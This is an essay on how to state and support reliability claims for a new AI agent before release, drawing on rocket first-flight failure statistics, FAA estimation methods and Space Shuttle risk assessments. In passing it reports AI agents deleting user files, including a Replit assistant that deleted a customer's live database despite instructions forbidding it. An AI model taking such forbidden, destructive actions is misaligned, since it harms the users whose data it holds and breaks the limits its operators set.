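# What reliability can honestly be claimed for a novel AI system before deployment

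## What does a reliability claim say, and what can support it before release?

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its stated job without failure, over a stated amount of use and under stated conditions. Engineers usually estimate it by counting how often pumps, brakes or aircraft engines of a given type have broken down in service. On the day of release, the developer of a new artificial intelligence (AI) system has a design and some test results but no such count. Customers and regulators still want to know how often the system will fail.

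Suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks on a user's computer. The claim "it is reliable" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. The developer could instead claim that "it deletes data it should keep in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of this kind, with 95% confidence". This specifies the failure, the kind of task, the unit of use, the maximum failure rate and the confidence level. A customer with enough tasks and a way to detect lost files could check it.

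The second claim also lets the customer estimate how often deletions will happen. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and tasks fail independently, the chance of getting through n tasks without a deletion is 0.999^n, which is about 90% for 100 tasks and 37% for 1,000. A company that gives the agent 2,000 tasks a day should expect about two deletions daily. The company can then decide whether that is tolerable, which it may be with good backups but probably isn't without them.

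### Failure, exposure and conditions

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) says that a reliability claim should define failure, specify the operating conditions, and provide documented evidence.

Failure is harder to define for an agent than for a light bulb, because an agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route, such as using a password without authorisation. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures whatever the final answer. They count a system as succeeding when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the task to a person. An agent that handed back half its tasks could look very reliable by this standard while being of little use, so a developer who uses this definition should also publish the share of tasks handed back.

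Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Pan and colleagues give a common summary of risk, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They add that severity is very uneven for agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. An average over all failures can look acceptable because most of them are harmless. It is safer to make a separate claim for each serious kind of failure, as the imaginary developer did for lost data. The bound on deletions does not cover other failures, such as leaked passwords.

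A failure rate also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that calendar time is often a poor measure of exposure for AI, and propose counting cycles of use, calls to the algorithm or, for self-driving cars, miles. The choice of unit can make a system look more reliable. If the imaginary agent makes 50 tool calls per task (a tool call is one use of an outside program, such as a file manager), one deletion per 1,000 tasks is the same as one per 50,000 tool calls.

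A count of failures gives a failure rate only if the exposure is also known. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 complained of the same failure as in the imaginary claim. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model had wiped files in "a handful" of cases, which OpenAI described as extremely rare. Five deletions would be a rate of one in a million if the model had done five million tasks, but one in 1,000 if it had done 5,000. The handful is also a minimum, because it includes only deletions that somebody noticed and reported. Collections of news reports also lack exposure. Hong and colleagues went through 126 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from the news, and judged 72 to be reliability failures, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. That proportion depends on what the news covers, and it can't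 be converted into a chance of injury per use.

Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that a claim covers. The words "of this kind" in the imaginary claim refer to them, and the GPT-5.6 deletions show how much they can matter. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that the deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access. These users were running it without a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits which files a program can touch) and without automatic review of its actions. A rate averaged over all users would understate the danger to these users and overstate it for everyone else.

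For a system that learned from data, the conditions on a reliability claim include the training data. According to Hong and colleagues, an object that never appeared in the training set lies outside the intended operating environment, even on an ordinary street in good weather. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case in April 2025 that depended on this condition. The company Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model only on academic writing, and that independent testers found an accuracy of 53 percent on general text, close to the 50 percent that random guessing would score on an even mix of human and machine writing.

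The last requirement is evidence. The FTC's final order allows Workado to make claims about its detectors only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires the company to keep that evidence. A precise figure doesn't remove the need for evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI-written summaries of patient data, advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" one below 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement the model made up.) The two limits are equal. A hospital would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe" and what the 100,000 units are. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate; the company denies any wrongdoing.

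Comparisons are a weaker kind of claim. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the new model "significantly less likely" to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data. This helps someone choose between models, but a customer can't use it to estimate how many deletions to expect when the baseline rate is unknown.

### Why accuracy on a benchmark is a different quantity

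Developers mostly publish benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the system got right, often on a single attempt at each. Suppose an agent scores 90% and is then used for a routine job once every working day. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of two weeks (ten runs) without a failure is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The independence matters because another agent could also score 90% by always solving the same nine tasks out of ten and always failing the tenth. Given ten attempts at each task, that agent would succeed every time on 90% of the tasks. So the same accuracy is compatible with anything from 35% to 90% on this stricter measure, depending on how the failures are spread. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of this difference, which runs each task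 several times, takes the share p of runs that succeed, computes (2p − 1)² and averages over tasks. The agent with fixed failures scores 1, while the agent that fails at random one time in ten scores about 0.64 if there are many runs.

The distinction matters in practice because users can learn which tasks the agent consistently fails and do those themselves. If failures are random, users have to check everything the agent does.

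Accuracy scores also don't show how serious a failure is. A benchmark may count a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally, as one failed task. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Fixed benchmarks also keep constant some conditions that change in real use, such as the wording of a request or the format in which a database returns its results.

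The choice of test tasks can raise or lower a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, includes tests of whether the model produces forbidden content. OpenAI built them around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A test made of easy cases would understate the failure rate. A score is an estimate of the failure rate in use only if the mixture of test tasks resembles actual use.

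Agents may not become reliable simply because models get more accurate. Across the models Rabanser and colleagues tested, reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. They grant that an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but argue that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They also say that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a good assistant, because a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it runs unattended.

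### What can stand behind a claim before release

A design argument, test results, and the system's record in use can each support a reliability claim. A design argument gives reasons why failures should be rare. For example, an agent without permission to write to a folder cannot delete the files in it, provided the permission system works. Tests show what happened on the tasks the developer thought to try. The record in use covers the tasks customers brought, including those nobody had imagined, but a novel system has no such record before release.

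How novel a system is depends on how much of an older system's record carries over to it. Under US launch rules, for example, the failure estimate for a rocket with fewer than two flights must take account of the flights of other vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. From the second flight on, the estimate must include the rocket's own results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited comments in August 2025 on a draft guide to these rules, and the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* sets out which changes make a rocket new. The old record still applies after a joint is redesigned or a guidance algorithm is refined and, in most cases, after a repair following an accident. It counts for less, or for nothing, if the rocket has a substantially upgraded stage, a different type of propulsion, a new developer or a new combination of previously flown stages.

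Pan and colleagues are stricter about AI. They want the developer to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. It is hard to know what a change to a language model affects, since retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. A new model inside a familiar product therefore looks more like a new rocket stage than a redesigned joint, and months of good service under the old model are weaker evidence than they appear. An agent assembled from a known model and known tools resembles the vehicle built from stages that have already flown.

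Without a record of its own, a new system leaves its developer with a few ways of arriving at a number.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) quantifies the design argument. Analysts list the ways the system could fail, estimate a probability for each, and add them up. The total omits any failure the analysts didn't think of. The FAA accepts such calculations as an input only where the result agrees with flight history, and observes that real reliability is typically far below the design target until a system is very mature.

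A reference class is a set of earlier systems whose record is used to estimate the reliability of a new system that has no record of its own. Choosing the class is difficult. In a worked example, the FAA takes the first two flights of new rockets from new operators and finds 19 failures and 48 successes, a failure rate of 28%. It then splits the group by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was brand-new. One subgroup failed on 10 of 14 flights, or 71%. The other two had failure rates of 15% and 19%, too close to treat as different. The estimate for a new operator could therefore be 28% or 71%, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary. The FAA wants a logical reason for any boundary as well as a statistical difference, so an analyst shouldn't separate out every fourth flight just because its failure rate happens to differ. The choice is even more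 open for an AI agent, whose reference class might be the same company's earlier models, all coding agents, or all software that can delete files.

A confidence bound shows which failure rates a limited number of tests can rule out. A 95% upper bound is a ceiling chosen so that, if the true failure rate were any higher, results as good as those observed would occur less than 5% of the time. If an agent completes ten test tasks without a failure, the ceiling is about 26%, because an agent that fails 26% of the time would still complete all ten about one time in twenty. The bound accounts only for chance in the selection of test tasks. If the tasks differ from what customers will ask for, or if the testers overlooked some of the deletions, the "95% confidence" in the imaginary claim does not cover the resulting error.

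### Why rockets are a useful record

Each of these methods yields a number before release, but how well such numbers match later performance is an open question. Rocket launches provide an unusually good record for answering it. Many organisations have built many separate designs, and they analyse and ground-test them extensively before the first launch because a failure can destroy the vehicle and its payload within minutes. The results are public and mostly clear. A rocket's first flight, like an AI system's release, comes after all of the design work and before any experience in use.

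"Mostly" is needed because the definition of failure matters here as well. The FAA is concerned with the safety of people on the ground, so it counts a flight as failed if debris strays outside the planned area, even if the satellite reaches its orbit. If a satellite reaches its planned orbit but never switches on, the launch succeeded by the FAA's definition, even though the owner has lost the satellite.

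A bigger difference between the two fields is that the developer of an AI agent can run the complete system thousands of times before release, at modest cost. A rocket builder can test engines and stages on the ground, but cannot test the whole vehicle in flight until the first launch. The launch record is therefore best read as evidence about careful design and the testing of parts, and much less about what large numbers of full trials could add.

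## How often do new rockets fail on their first flights, and how much does careful design help?

Nearly half of new rockets fail on their first attempt to reach orbit. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025), published by the launch database company Seradata, covers rockets that first flew between 2010 and March 2025. It reports 18 failures in 40 first flights (45%), 7 in 26 second flights (27%) and 1 in 18 third flights (6%). Launches in general, most of which use established rockets, fail far less often. Todd (2025), in *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses*, counted eight failures in 259 orbital attempts, or 3%.

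Seradata's table has only 39 rows, and 18 of them list a failed first flight, which would make the rate 46%. The missing row matters little compared with the uncertainty from having so few rockets. For 18 failures in 40, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 62%.

Older counts give similar results. Day (2006), in *Our rockets always blow up*, counted 21 failures and two partial successes across 48 rocket families, starting with Sputnik's launcher. The Space Review's *First flight facts* leaves out the early years, when few people knew how to build a launcher, and still reports 14 failures in 29 first flights between 1980 and March 2002. The lists overlap, so they aren't independent evidence. New rockets still failed about as often in 2015 as in 1965, although engineers had far better computers. This may be partly because more of the recent rockets came from beginners.

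Chance can easily look like a trend in numbers this small. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* (2013) noted that only 3 of the 10 new rockets since 2000 had failed on their first flights, compared with half of those since 1990, and concluded that new rockets were becoming more reliable. But of the 35 rockets in the later table that flew after that article appeared, 18 failed.

Twelve more new rockets made their first flights between April 2025 and early December 2026, not counting new versions of existing rockets. Four failed: Australia's Eris, South Korea's Hanbit-Nano, and China's Ceres-2 and Tianlong-3. Adding the twelve to the 39 rows gives 22 failures in 51 first flights, or 43%, with an interval of about 29% to 58%.

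### What counts as a failed flight

Seradata counts the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6, in July 2024, as a failure but gives no reason. The rocket reached orbit and released several small satellites. A power unit in the upper stage then stopped working, so the stage couldn't make its final burn and stayed in orbit with two capsules that it should have sent back to Earth. Counting the flight as a success would change the total from 18 failures in 39 to 17.

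The astronomer Jonathan McDowell tried to make such judgements less crude by scoring launches in fractions. In Jonathan's Space Report's *Launch Vehicle Statistics* (2012), a full success scores 1, a usable but inaccurate orbit 0.75 and an unusable orbit 0.40. A rocket that delivers its main payload but never releases a secondary one also scores 0.75. When McDowell has to classify a launch as simply a success or a failure, he counts 0.75 or less as a failure, though he acknowledges that one could argue for a lower threshold. Ariane 6's first flight would score about 0.75. A Falcon 9 flight in October 2012 delivered its main cargo perfectly but left a secondary satellite in an unusable orbit. McDowell scores it 0.85, which counts as a success, while Seradata lists it as a failure.

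Over a long record, these choices about what counts as a failure can raise the failure rate by more than half. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) lists 52 flights with launch-vehicle errors among 795 American launches between 1980 and 2015. In 31 of these the payload never reached orbit, in 13 it reached the wrong orbit, and in 8 it reached the right orbit after trouble on the way or with damage from the ascent. The failure rate is 6.5% if all 52 count as failures and 3.9% if only the 31 do.

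A company may choose an even easier standard. The chief executive of Isar Aerospace, which built Spectrum, called the rocket's 30-second flight "a great success". Gilmour Space described Eris's 14-second flight in similar words, according to Live Science's *After 54-year wait, Australia's first attempt at an orbital rocket crashes*. Neither statement is absurd, because a test flight can yield useful data without getting anywhere near orbit. But a developer that defines success only after the flight can call almost any result a success.

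### Learning, or weak rockets dropping out?

The fall in the failure rate from 45% to 27% to 6% over three flights may reflect learning, but it could also occur because the builders of bad rockets stop flying them. If five of ten new rockets always work and five never do, and the builders of the bad ones give up after one attempt, the failure rate drops from 50% on first flights to zero on second flights even though nobody has improved anything.

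Builders abandoned four of the rockets in Seradata's table (RS1, Terran 1, Spark 1 and Zhuque-1) after a single failed flight. ABL, which built RS1, had raised more than $500 million and turned to missiles the year after the failure (Kulu, *Small Launchers 2025*, 2025). For beginners between 1980 and 2002, The Space Review gives failure rates of 73%, 57% and 33% on first, second and third flights, and attributes the improvement as much to firms disappearing as to firms learning. Spectrum also crashed on its first flight, but it reached orbit on its second in September 2026, 17 months later (Space Daily, *Europe has launched satellites aboard its own rockets for decades*, 2026).

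In Seradata's table, 26 rockets flew at least twice. Thirteen of them failed on their first flight and seven on their second. Eight failed and then succeeded, while two succeeded and then failed. Because both counts cover the same 26 rockets, dropouts can't explain the fall in failures, and some learning is the natural explanation. The evidence is thin, though, because a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time if nothing had changed between flights.

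The result of a rocket's first flight is an even weaker guide to the result of its second. Second flights failed in 5 of 13 cases after a failed first flight and in 2 of 13 after a successful one. That might mean that a first failure is a sign of a badly run programme, but a gap at least this wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The table also contains at least one error. Seradata marks the second attempt of Japan's SS-520, in February 2018, as a failure, but it put a small satellite into orbit. Correcting this entry changes 5 of 13 to 4 of 13.

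The third-flight failure rate, 1 in 18, is the least reliable. Its 95% interval reaches up to 27%, the same as the rate for second flights. The sample also favours rockets that had already succeeded, since the table includes a third flight for 15 of the 19 rockets that succeeded on their second flight but only 3 of the 7 that failed. Some third flights are missing only because the rocket hadn't flown again by March 2025, or because Seradata left the flight out, as it did with the successful return of China's Long March 5 in December 2019. Two rockets in the table have since failed on their third flights, Japan's KAIROS in 2026 after two failures and the American New Glenn after two successes.

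### Why a NASA count is so much lower

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018), engineers working for NASA, counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new rockets, or 10%. That is far lower than the 38% in Seradata's table, which lists 25 failures in 65 first and second flights.

| Count | Period | Rockets included | Flights included | Failures |
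|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | to March 2006 | each rocket family once | 48 first flights | 21, plus 2 partial |
| The Space Review | 1980 to March 2002 | not directly derived from an existing rocket | 29 first flights | 14 |
| Seradata | 2010 to March 2025 | new rockets | 39 first flights | 18 |
| Cross and Vesely | 1980 to 2017 | new and significantly modified models, experienced developers only | 151 first and second flights | 15 |

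Cross and Vesely included only developers with at least five successful launches, and experience seems to matter a good deal. In The Space Review's count, experienced companies failed on 33% of first flights and beginners on 73%. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) has a nearly identical split, with 5 failures in 18 launches for experienced developers and 8 in 11 for newcomers. Seradata's table shows a similar pattern when sorted by hand. Twelve of its 39 rockets were a private company's first attempt at orbit, and nine of those failed. The other 27 came mostly from state programmes and established manufacturers, and nine of them failed.

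These comparisons don't isolate the effect of experience. Beginners mostly build small rockets, and The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a research centre that advises the US government on launches, found that small rockets have a worse record than medium-sized ones. Beginners also tend to have less money for testing. But even if experience explains the whole difference between the groups, experienced developers with truly new rockets still failed about 30% of the time, three times Cross and Vesely's figure.

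Their definition of "new" could account for most of what remains. They count any model with a significant change, such as a different upper stage or another arrangement of boosters. The American Atlas 5 and Delta 4 therefore each appear nine times in their chart, while Day lists each once. Including such variants can greatly lower the average failure rate. Suppose 30 of the 151 flights involved truly new rockets and a third of those failed. That would make 10 failures, leaving 5 among the other 121 flights, or 4%, close to the rate for launches in general.

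The flights since March 2025 fit this explanation, though there are few of them. Four of the 12 new rockets failed on their first flights, compared with one of nine new versions of existing rockets. The new version that failed was a Vulcan with six boosters, lost in November 2026 with 40 satellites aboard. The loss was the first outright failure for its manufacturer, United Launch Alliance, according to CBS News' *United Launch Alliance loses Vulcan rocket and 40 Amazon Leo internet satellites* (2026). Cross and Vesely would count it as a failed first flight, whereas Seradata's table still lists Vulcan's first flight as the success of January 2024.

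A modified rocket does better largely because it inherits parts that have already flown, so "inherited parts" and "a loose definition of new" are not really separate explanations. Inheritance can also hide a predecessor's failures. Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn't the whole story*, traced nine of the rockets behind Day's 25 successful first flights to earlier missiles or other proven vehicles. The Atlas B launcher, for example, grew out of the Atlas A missile, which took three tries to fly successfully. Day's list counts Atlas B as a first-flight success and doesn't include the missile's failures.

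The chart in Cross and Vesely's paper also names only American rockets, and the available figures don't show how much that contributes. Regardless, 10% is a reasonable starting point for an established American manufacturer changing a rocket it already flies, but far too optimistic for a new company with a new design. Similarly, an AI developer could report a much better record of first releases by counting every model update as a new system than by counting only new generations of models.

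### How much credit does careful preparation deserve?

Cross and Vesely also ask how far a good assurance programme should lower the estimate for a particular rocket. Assurance means the reviews, inspections and tests a builder uses to try to find faults before flight. Cross and Vesely use the example of an imaginary rocket with two stages and two solid boosters. For each kind of part, they divide past failures on first and second flights by the number of such parts flown, then multiply the result by the number of those parts on the new rocket.

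| Part | Failures / parts flown | Number on the example rocket | Chance of failure without credit | With credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid motors | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
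| Fairing separation (shedding the nose cover) | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Steering of the engine nozzles | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |

If the parts fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 0.134 without credit and 0.089 with it, a reduction of about a third.

Cross and Vesely treat the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and some of the steering as if they had already made five flights on this rocket, because other rockets have used them successfully. The new first-stage engine, fairing and software get no such credit, however carefully the team designed them. About seven-tenths of the reduction comes from the upper-stage engines, where the starting figure is based on three past failures. The example therefore estimates the benefit of reusing proven parts, but doesn't measure the effect of careful design or inspection.

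Cross and Vesely allow credit for assurance: if a programme finds and corrects every hidden defect before launch, its first flight can count as equivalent to one after ten flights. On their scale, this lowers the failure probability from 0.134 to 0.013, or 1 in 75. The problem is with the scale, which they calculate by assuming that no flight fails. Its values match those from a standard form of statistical updating.

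The calculation uses a beta distribution, a common way of describing uncertainty about a failure rate. One can think of it as an imaginary record that the real flights then extend. Here the imaginary record is worth about 1.1 flights and contains 0.147 failures, so it starts at 0.147/1.1, or 0.134. After n real flights without a failure, the estimate becomes

0.147 / (1.1 + n)

This gives 0.070 after one clean flight, 0.024 after five and 0.013 after ten, matching Cross and Vesely's values to the precision they print. The formula has no term for a repair, a review or a design change. The estimate falls only because successful flights make it less likely that this rocket is one of the bad ones. A programme that has made no flights has no such evidence. Whether its preparation counts for as much as ten successful flights is a judgement that Cross and Vesely say the analyst must justify and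 document.

The result also depends heavily on the weight of the imaginary record. That record counts as only 1.1 flights, so a few real flights outweigh it. By the same formula, a failure on the first flight would raise the estimated failure probability from 0.134 to about 0.55. The FAA's 2005 guide uses a more cautious method, which gives 0.07, or 1 in 14, for a rocket with ten successful flights and no failures. The guide also allows a calculation that starts from one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights, which gives 1 in 12. The same ten successes can therefore produce estimates from 1 in 12 to 1 in 75, depending on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

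None of these counts directly measures the benefit of assurance. That would require grading the preparation of many rockets before launch, then comparing the results of the well-prepared and the badly prepared. Go and colleagues offer a rough idea of the most that design work could prevent. They attribute 35% of the 52 errors in their American record to design and 48% to process, which covers mistakes in manufacturing, assembly, inspection, repair and software. The rest were due to weather or had no known cause. Even a perfect design would not have prevented a process error such as a technician connecting the wrong wires. These figures are for all flights, and the share of design errors may well be higher on first flights.

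### Ariane 5 and Saturn V

Counting an inherited part's record toward a new rocket's reliability assumes that the new rocket will use the part much as the old one did. Ariane 5 is the best-known case where that assumption failed. Its experienced builders took the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's motion and orientation, from Ariane 4, where it had worked on dozens of flights. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 swerved off course and broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff.

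The fault was in a software routine that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running briefly after liftoff so that the launch team could restart quickly if they stopped the countdown at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers left it in. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had worked out that the number would never get that high on Ariane 4, so they didn't protect the conversion against an overflow. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the error data from the failed unit as real flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

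An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that nobody had tested the unit against Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and that doing so on the ground could have exposed the fault. The unit had a good record, but only under Ariane 4's operating conditions. Any reliability estimate that counted its earlier flights without considering those conditions would have rated it among the safest parts of the rocket. The FAA's guide gives a similar warning about operating conditions, using the Space Shuttle's temperature-sensitive O-ring seals as its example.

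Ground tests would have caught the fault in Ariane 5's software, but some parts of a rocket are hard to test realistically on the ground. Nine of the 15 failures in Cross and Vesely's count occurred in upper-stage engines, stage separation or fairing separation, which have to work at high altitude after the stress of the ascent. Seradata reported that Japan's H3 and the American Terran 1 were also lost to second-stage faults on their first flights.

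The Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, succeeded on its first flight after an exceptional amount of ground testing. Unstable combustion could destroy early versions of its main engine. Engineers repeatedly set off small explosive charges inside running engines until they had a design in which combustion became stable again by itself. They also fired the flight stages on test stands before launch, and shook a complete rocket in a tower to measure its vibrations. One of the rocket's second stages burst on its test stand in 1966. The third stage had already flown on a smaller rocket, the Saturn IB. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967 with all three stages live, and all of them worked.

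The Soviet N-1, built for the same purpose, is on Day's list of failures. Its engineers never test-fired the complete 30-engine first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed. The contrast suggests that testing large assemblies helps, but the American programme also had more money and better organisation, and we can't separate these causes by comparing only two rockets.

Saturn V still had faults after its successful first flight. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. One of the two engines stopped because of crossed wiring. At 95% confidence, one successful flight by itself rules out only failure rates above 95%.

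### How the FAA assigns a number to a new rocket

The FAA can't wait for a long flight record, because it has to judge the danger to people on the ground before a new rocket flies. In October 2000 it proposed assigning every rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. After 30 flights, the operator would use the rocket's own failure rate. The proposal was simple but ignored most of the evidence. A rocket with 14 successes would still have had the same 0.31 probability as an untried one. That figure was also far too low for newcomers, who had failed in 8 of 11 launches.

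The 2005 guide describes the fixed-value method as rigid and no longer uses it. For a rocket with fewer than two completed flights, the analyst starts from a reference class of similar vehicles. The baseline is the upper end of a 60% confidence interval around that class's average failure rate, a value that the true rate has about a 20% chance of exceeding. With the guide's figures, the baseline is about 40% for an experienced developer, whose reference class failed 28% of the time, and about 86% for a newcomer, whose reference class failed 73% of the time. The FAA may then adjust the baseline for the developer's experience and other factors.

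Erring towards a high estimate of the failure rate makes sense for protecting the public, but would be less useful to a customer who wants to know how many failures to expect. An AI developer with a short record will also need to say whether a published failure rate is a best estimate or a cautious ceiling, since the two can differ widely when there is so little evidence.

Once a rocket has completed two flights, the guide estimates its probability of failure from its own results. The estimate is the midpoint of the 60% interval, with a slight variation for rockets that have always succeeded or always failed. For the third flight, it is 0.28 after two successes and 0.72 after two failures. Two failures in eight flights also give 0.28. The FAA can move the estimate within the interval if, say, the operator has fixed the cause of a failure or has shown poor quality control.

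The current rule keeps this structure and sets no fixed number, so the first estimates still depend on which vehicles the analyst treats as similar. The 2005 guide lists five factors to consider (design, development process, the team's experience, the operator's earlier vehicles and the country) but notes that dividing the record by all five may be impractical. One of the two outside teams that reviewed a draft found that parts of the method fell short of strict statistical theory, but also that there were too few relevant flights for anyone to apply that theory in full.

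## Why do risk calculations made before a first flight come out too low?

The FAA's estimates start from the record of similar rockets, whereas a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from the new vehicle's design. The risk it calculates is usually too low, partly because analysts miss some ways the vehicle could fail and rate others as far less likely than they are. The Space Shuttle is the best-documented example. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, Challenger's in January 1986 and Columbia's in February 2003.

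### How a PRA reaches its number

Under NASA's (2004) procedures for its own projects, analysts first decide which outcome they care about, such as the loss of the crew, and study how the system works. They then list initiating events, which are the faults or outside events that could start an accident. An event tree traces each one forward through the points where something could stop the accident or make it worse. A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

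An imaginary spaceplane has three power units, any one of which can work the controls for landing. Each unit fails on 1 flight in 100. The fault tree for "no power at landing" requires all three to fail, so if they fail independently, the probability is 0.01³, or 1 in a million. But if 5% of each unit's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as contaminated fuel, the probability rises to about 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000, and independent failures add almost nothing to it.

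Now suppose that fuel leaks on 1 flight in 200, that a leak catches fire 1 time in 10, and that the fire destroys the controls 1 time in 5. Multiplying along this branch of the event tree gives 1 in 10,000. Together, the two scenarios have a probability of 6 in 10,000, or about 1 in 1,700. The analysts keep adding scenarios until they can't think of any more that matter. They then replace the single values with ranges to see how uncertain the total is, and rank the scenarios by probability.

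*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a real assessment of this kind, to which almost 200 engineers, astronauts, managers and others contributed. It estimated the chance of losing the Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 85 per flight. The largest risk was a strike by a micrometeoroid or orbital debris (1 in 277), followed by catastrophic main engine failure (1 in 652) and heat shield damage from debris shed during launch (1 in 840). The ten largest scenarios made up 74% of the total risk.

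The 90% range for the total risk ran from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. This range reflects only uncertainty about the probabilities in the model. A scenario missing from the model affects neither the total nor the range, so a narrow range doesn't show that the list of scenarios is complete.

Hamlin and colleagues note that their result agrees well with the flight record, which by then was two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model.

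### What the total leaves out

Analysts leave some risks out deliberately. The 2009 assessment excluded spacewalks, payloads and work on the ground, because these varied from mission to mission or fell outside the flight itself. An earlier assessment, from 1995, had a more serious gap. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that limited resources led its analysts to leave out several components and outside hazards, including micrometeoroids that hit anything other than the heat-shield tiles. Micrometeoroids and debris ranked first among the risks in the 2009 assessment.

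Other scenarios are missing from the calculations because nobody has thought of them. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) describes a software error that was on board the Shuttle's first flight and came to light less than six months later. The crew of the second flight were rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain in a simulator when all four main computers locked up. Two engines had failed in quick succession, and the timing had sent the program to a random place in its own code. The backup computer took over.

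NASA added flight software to the Shuttle's probabilistic risk assessment only late in the programme, partly because of Orr's analysis. Software errors then ranked sixth among the dangers, at 1 in 4,400. They don't appear among the ten largest risk scenarios in the 2009 assessment.

Failures that spread from one part of a system to another are especially easy to miss. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) gives the example of a device that kept hydrogen out of the Shuttle's water. NASA's analysis listed two effects of its failure, a weaker cooling unit and less room to store water. A member of the Council's committee found more, including the possible shutdown of the cooling units during descent. NASA had missed these because its rules confined each analysis to a single subsystem.

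Mistakes by people on the ground are hard to list too. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding drew on more than 50 failures and other serious incidents, mostly involving rockets and spacecraft, and traced most of them to human error. In 1999, for example, a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in the flight software. The checkers missed the error, the tests used default values instead of the flight values, and staff at the launch site noticed something odd but didn't pursue it properly. A model built from the failure rates of valves and circuits would not include such a sequence. But the collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often similar mistakes do no harm.

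A risk calculation can also include a scenario but give it far too low a probability. Before the Challenger accident, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 per flight, without a formal analysis. Studies that used this figure estimated the total risk at one in several thousand.

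The flight record pointed to a much higher failure rate. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his 1986 appendix to the report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that solid rockets had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought that very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring this below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, so even 1 in 100 for each would mean about 1 in 50 per flight, and a leaking booster seal destroyed Challenger on the Shuttle program's 25th flight.

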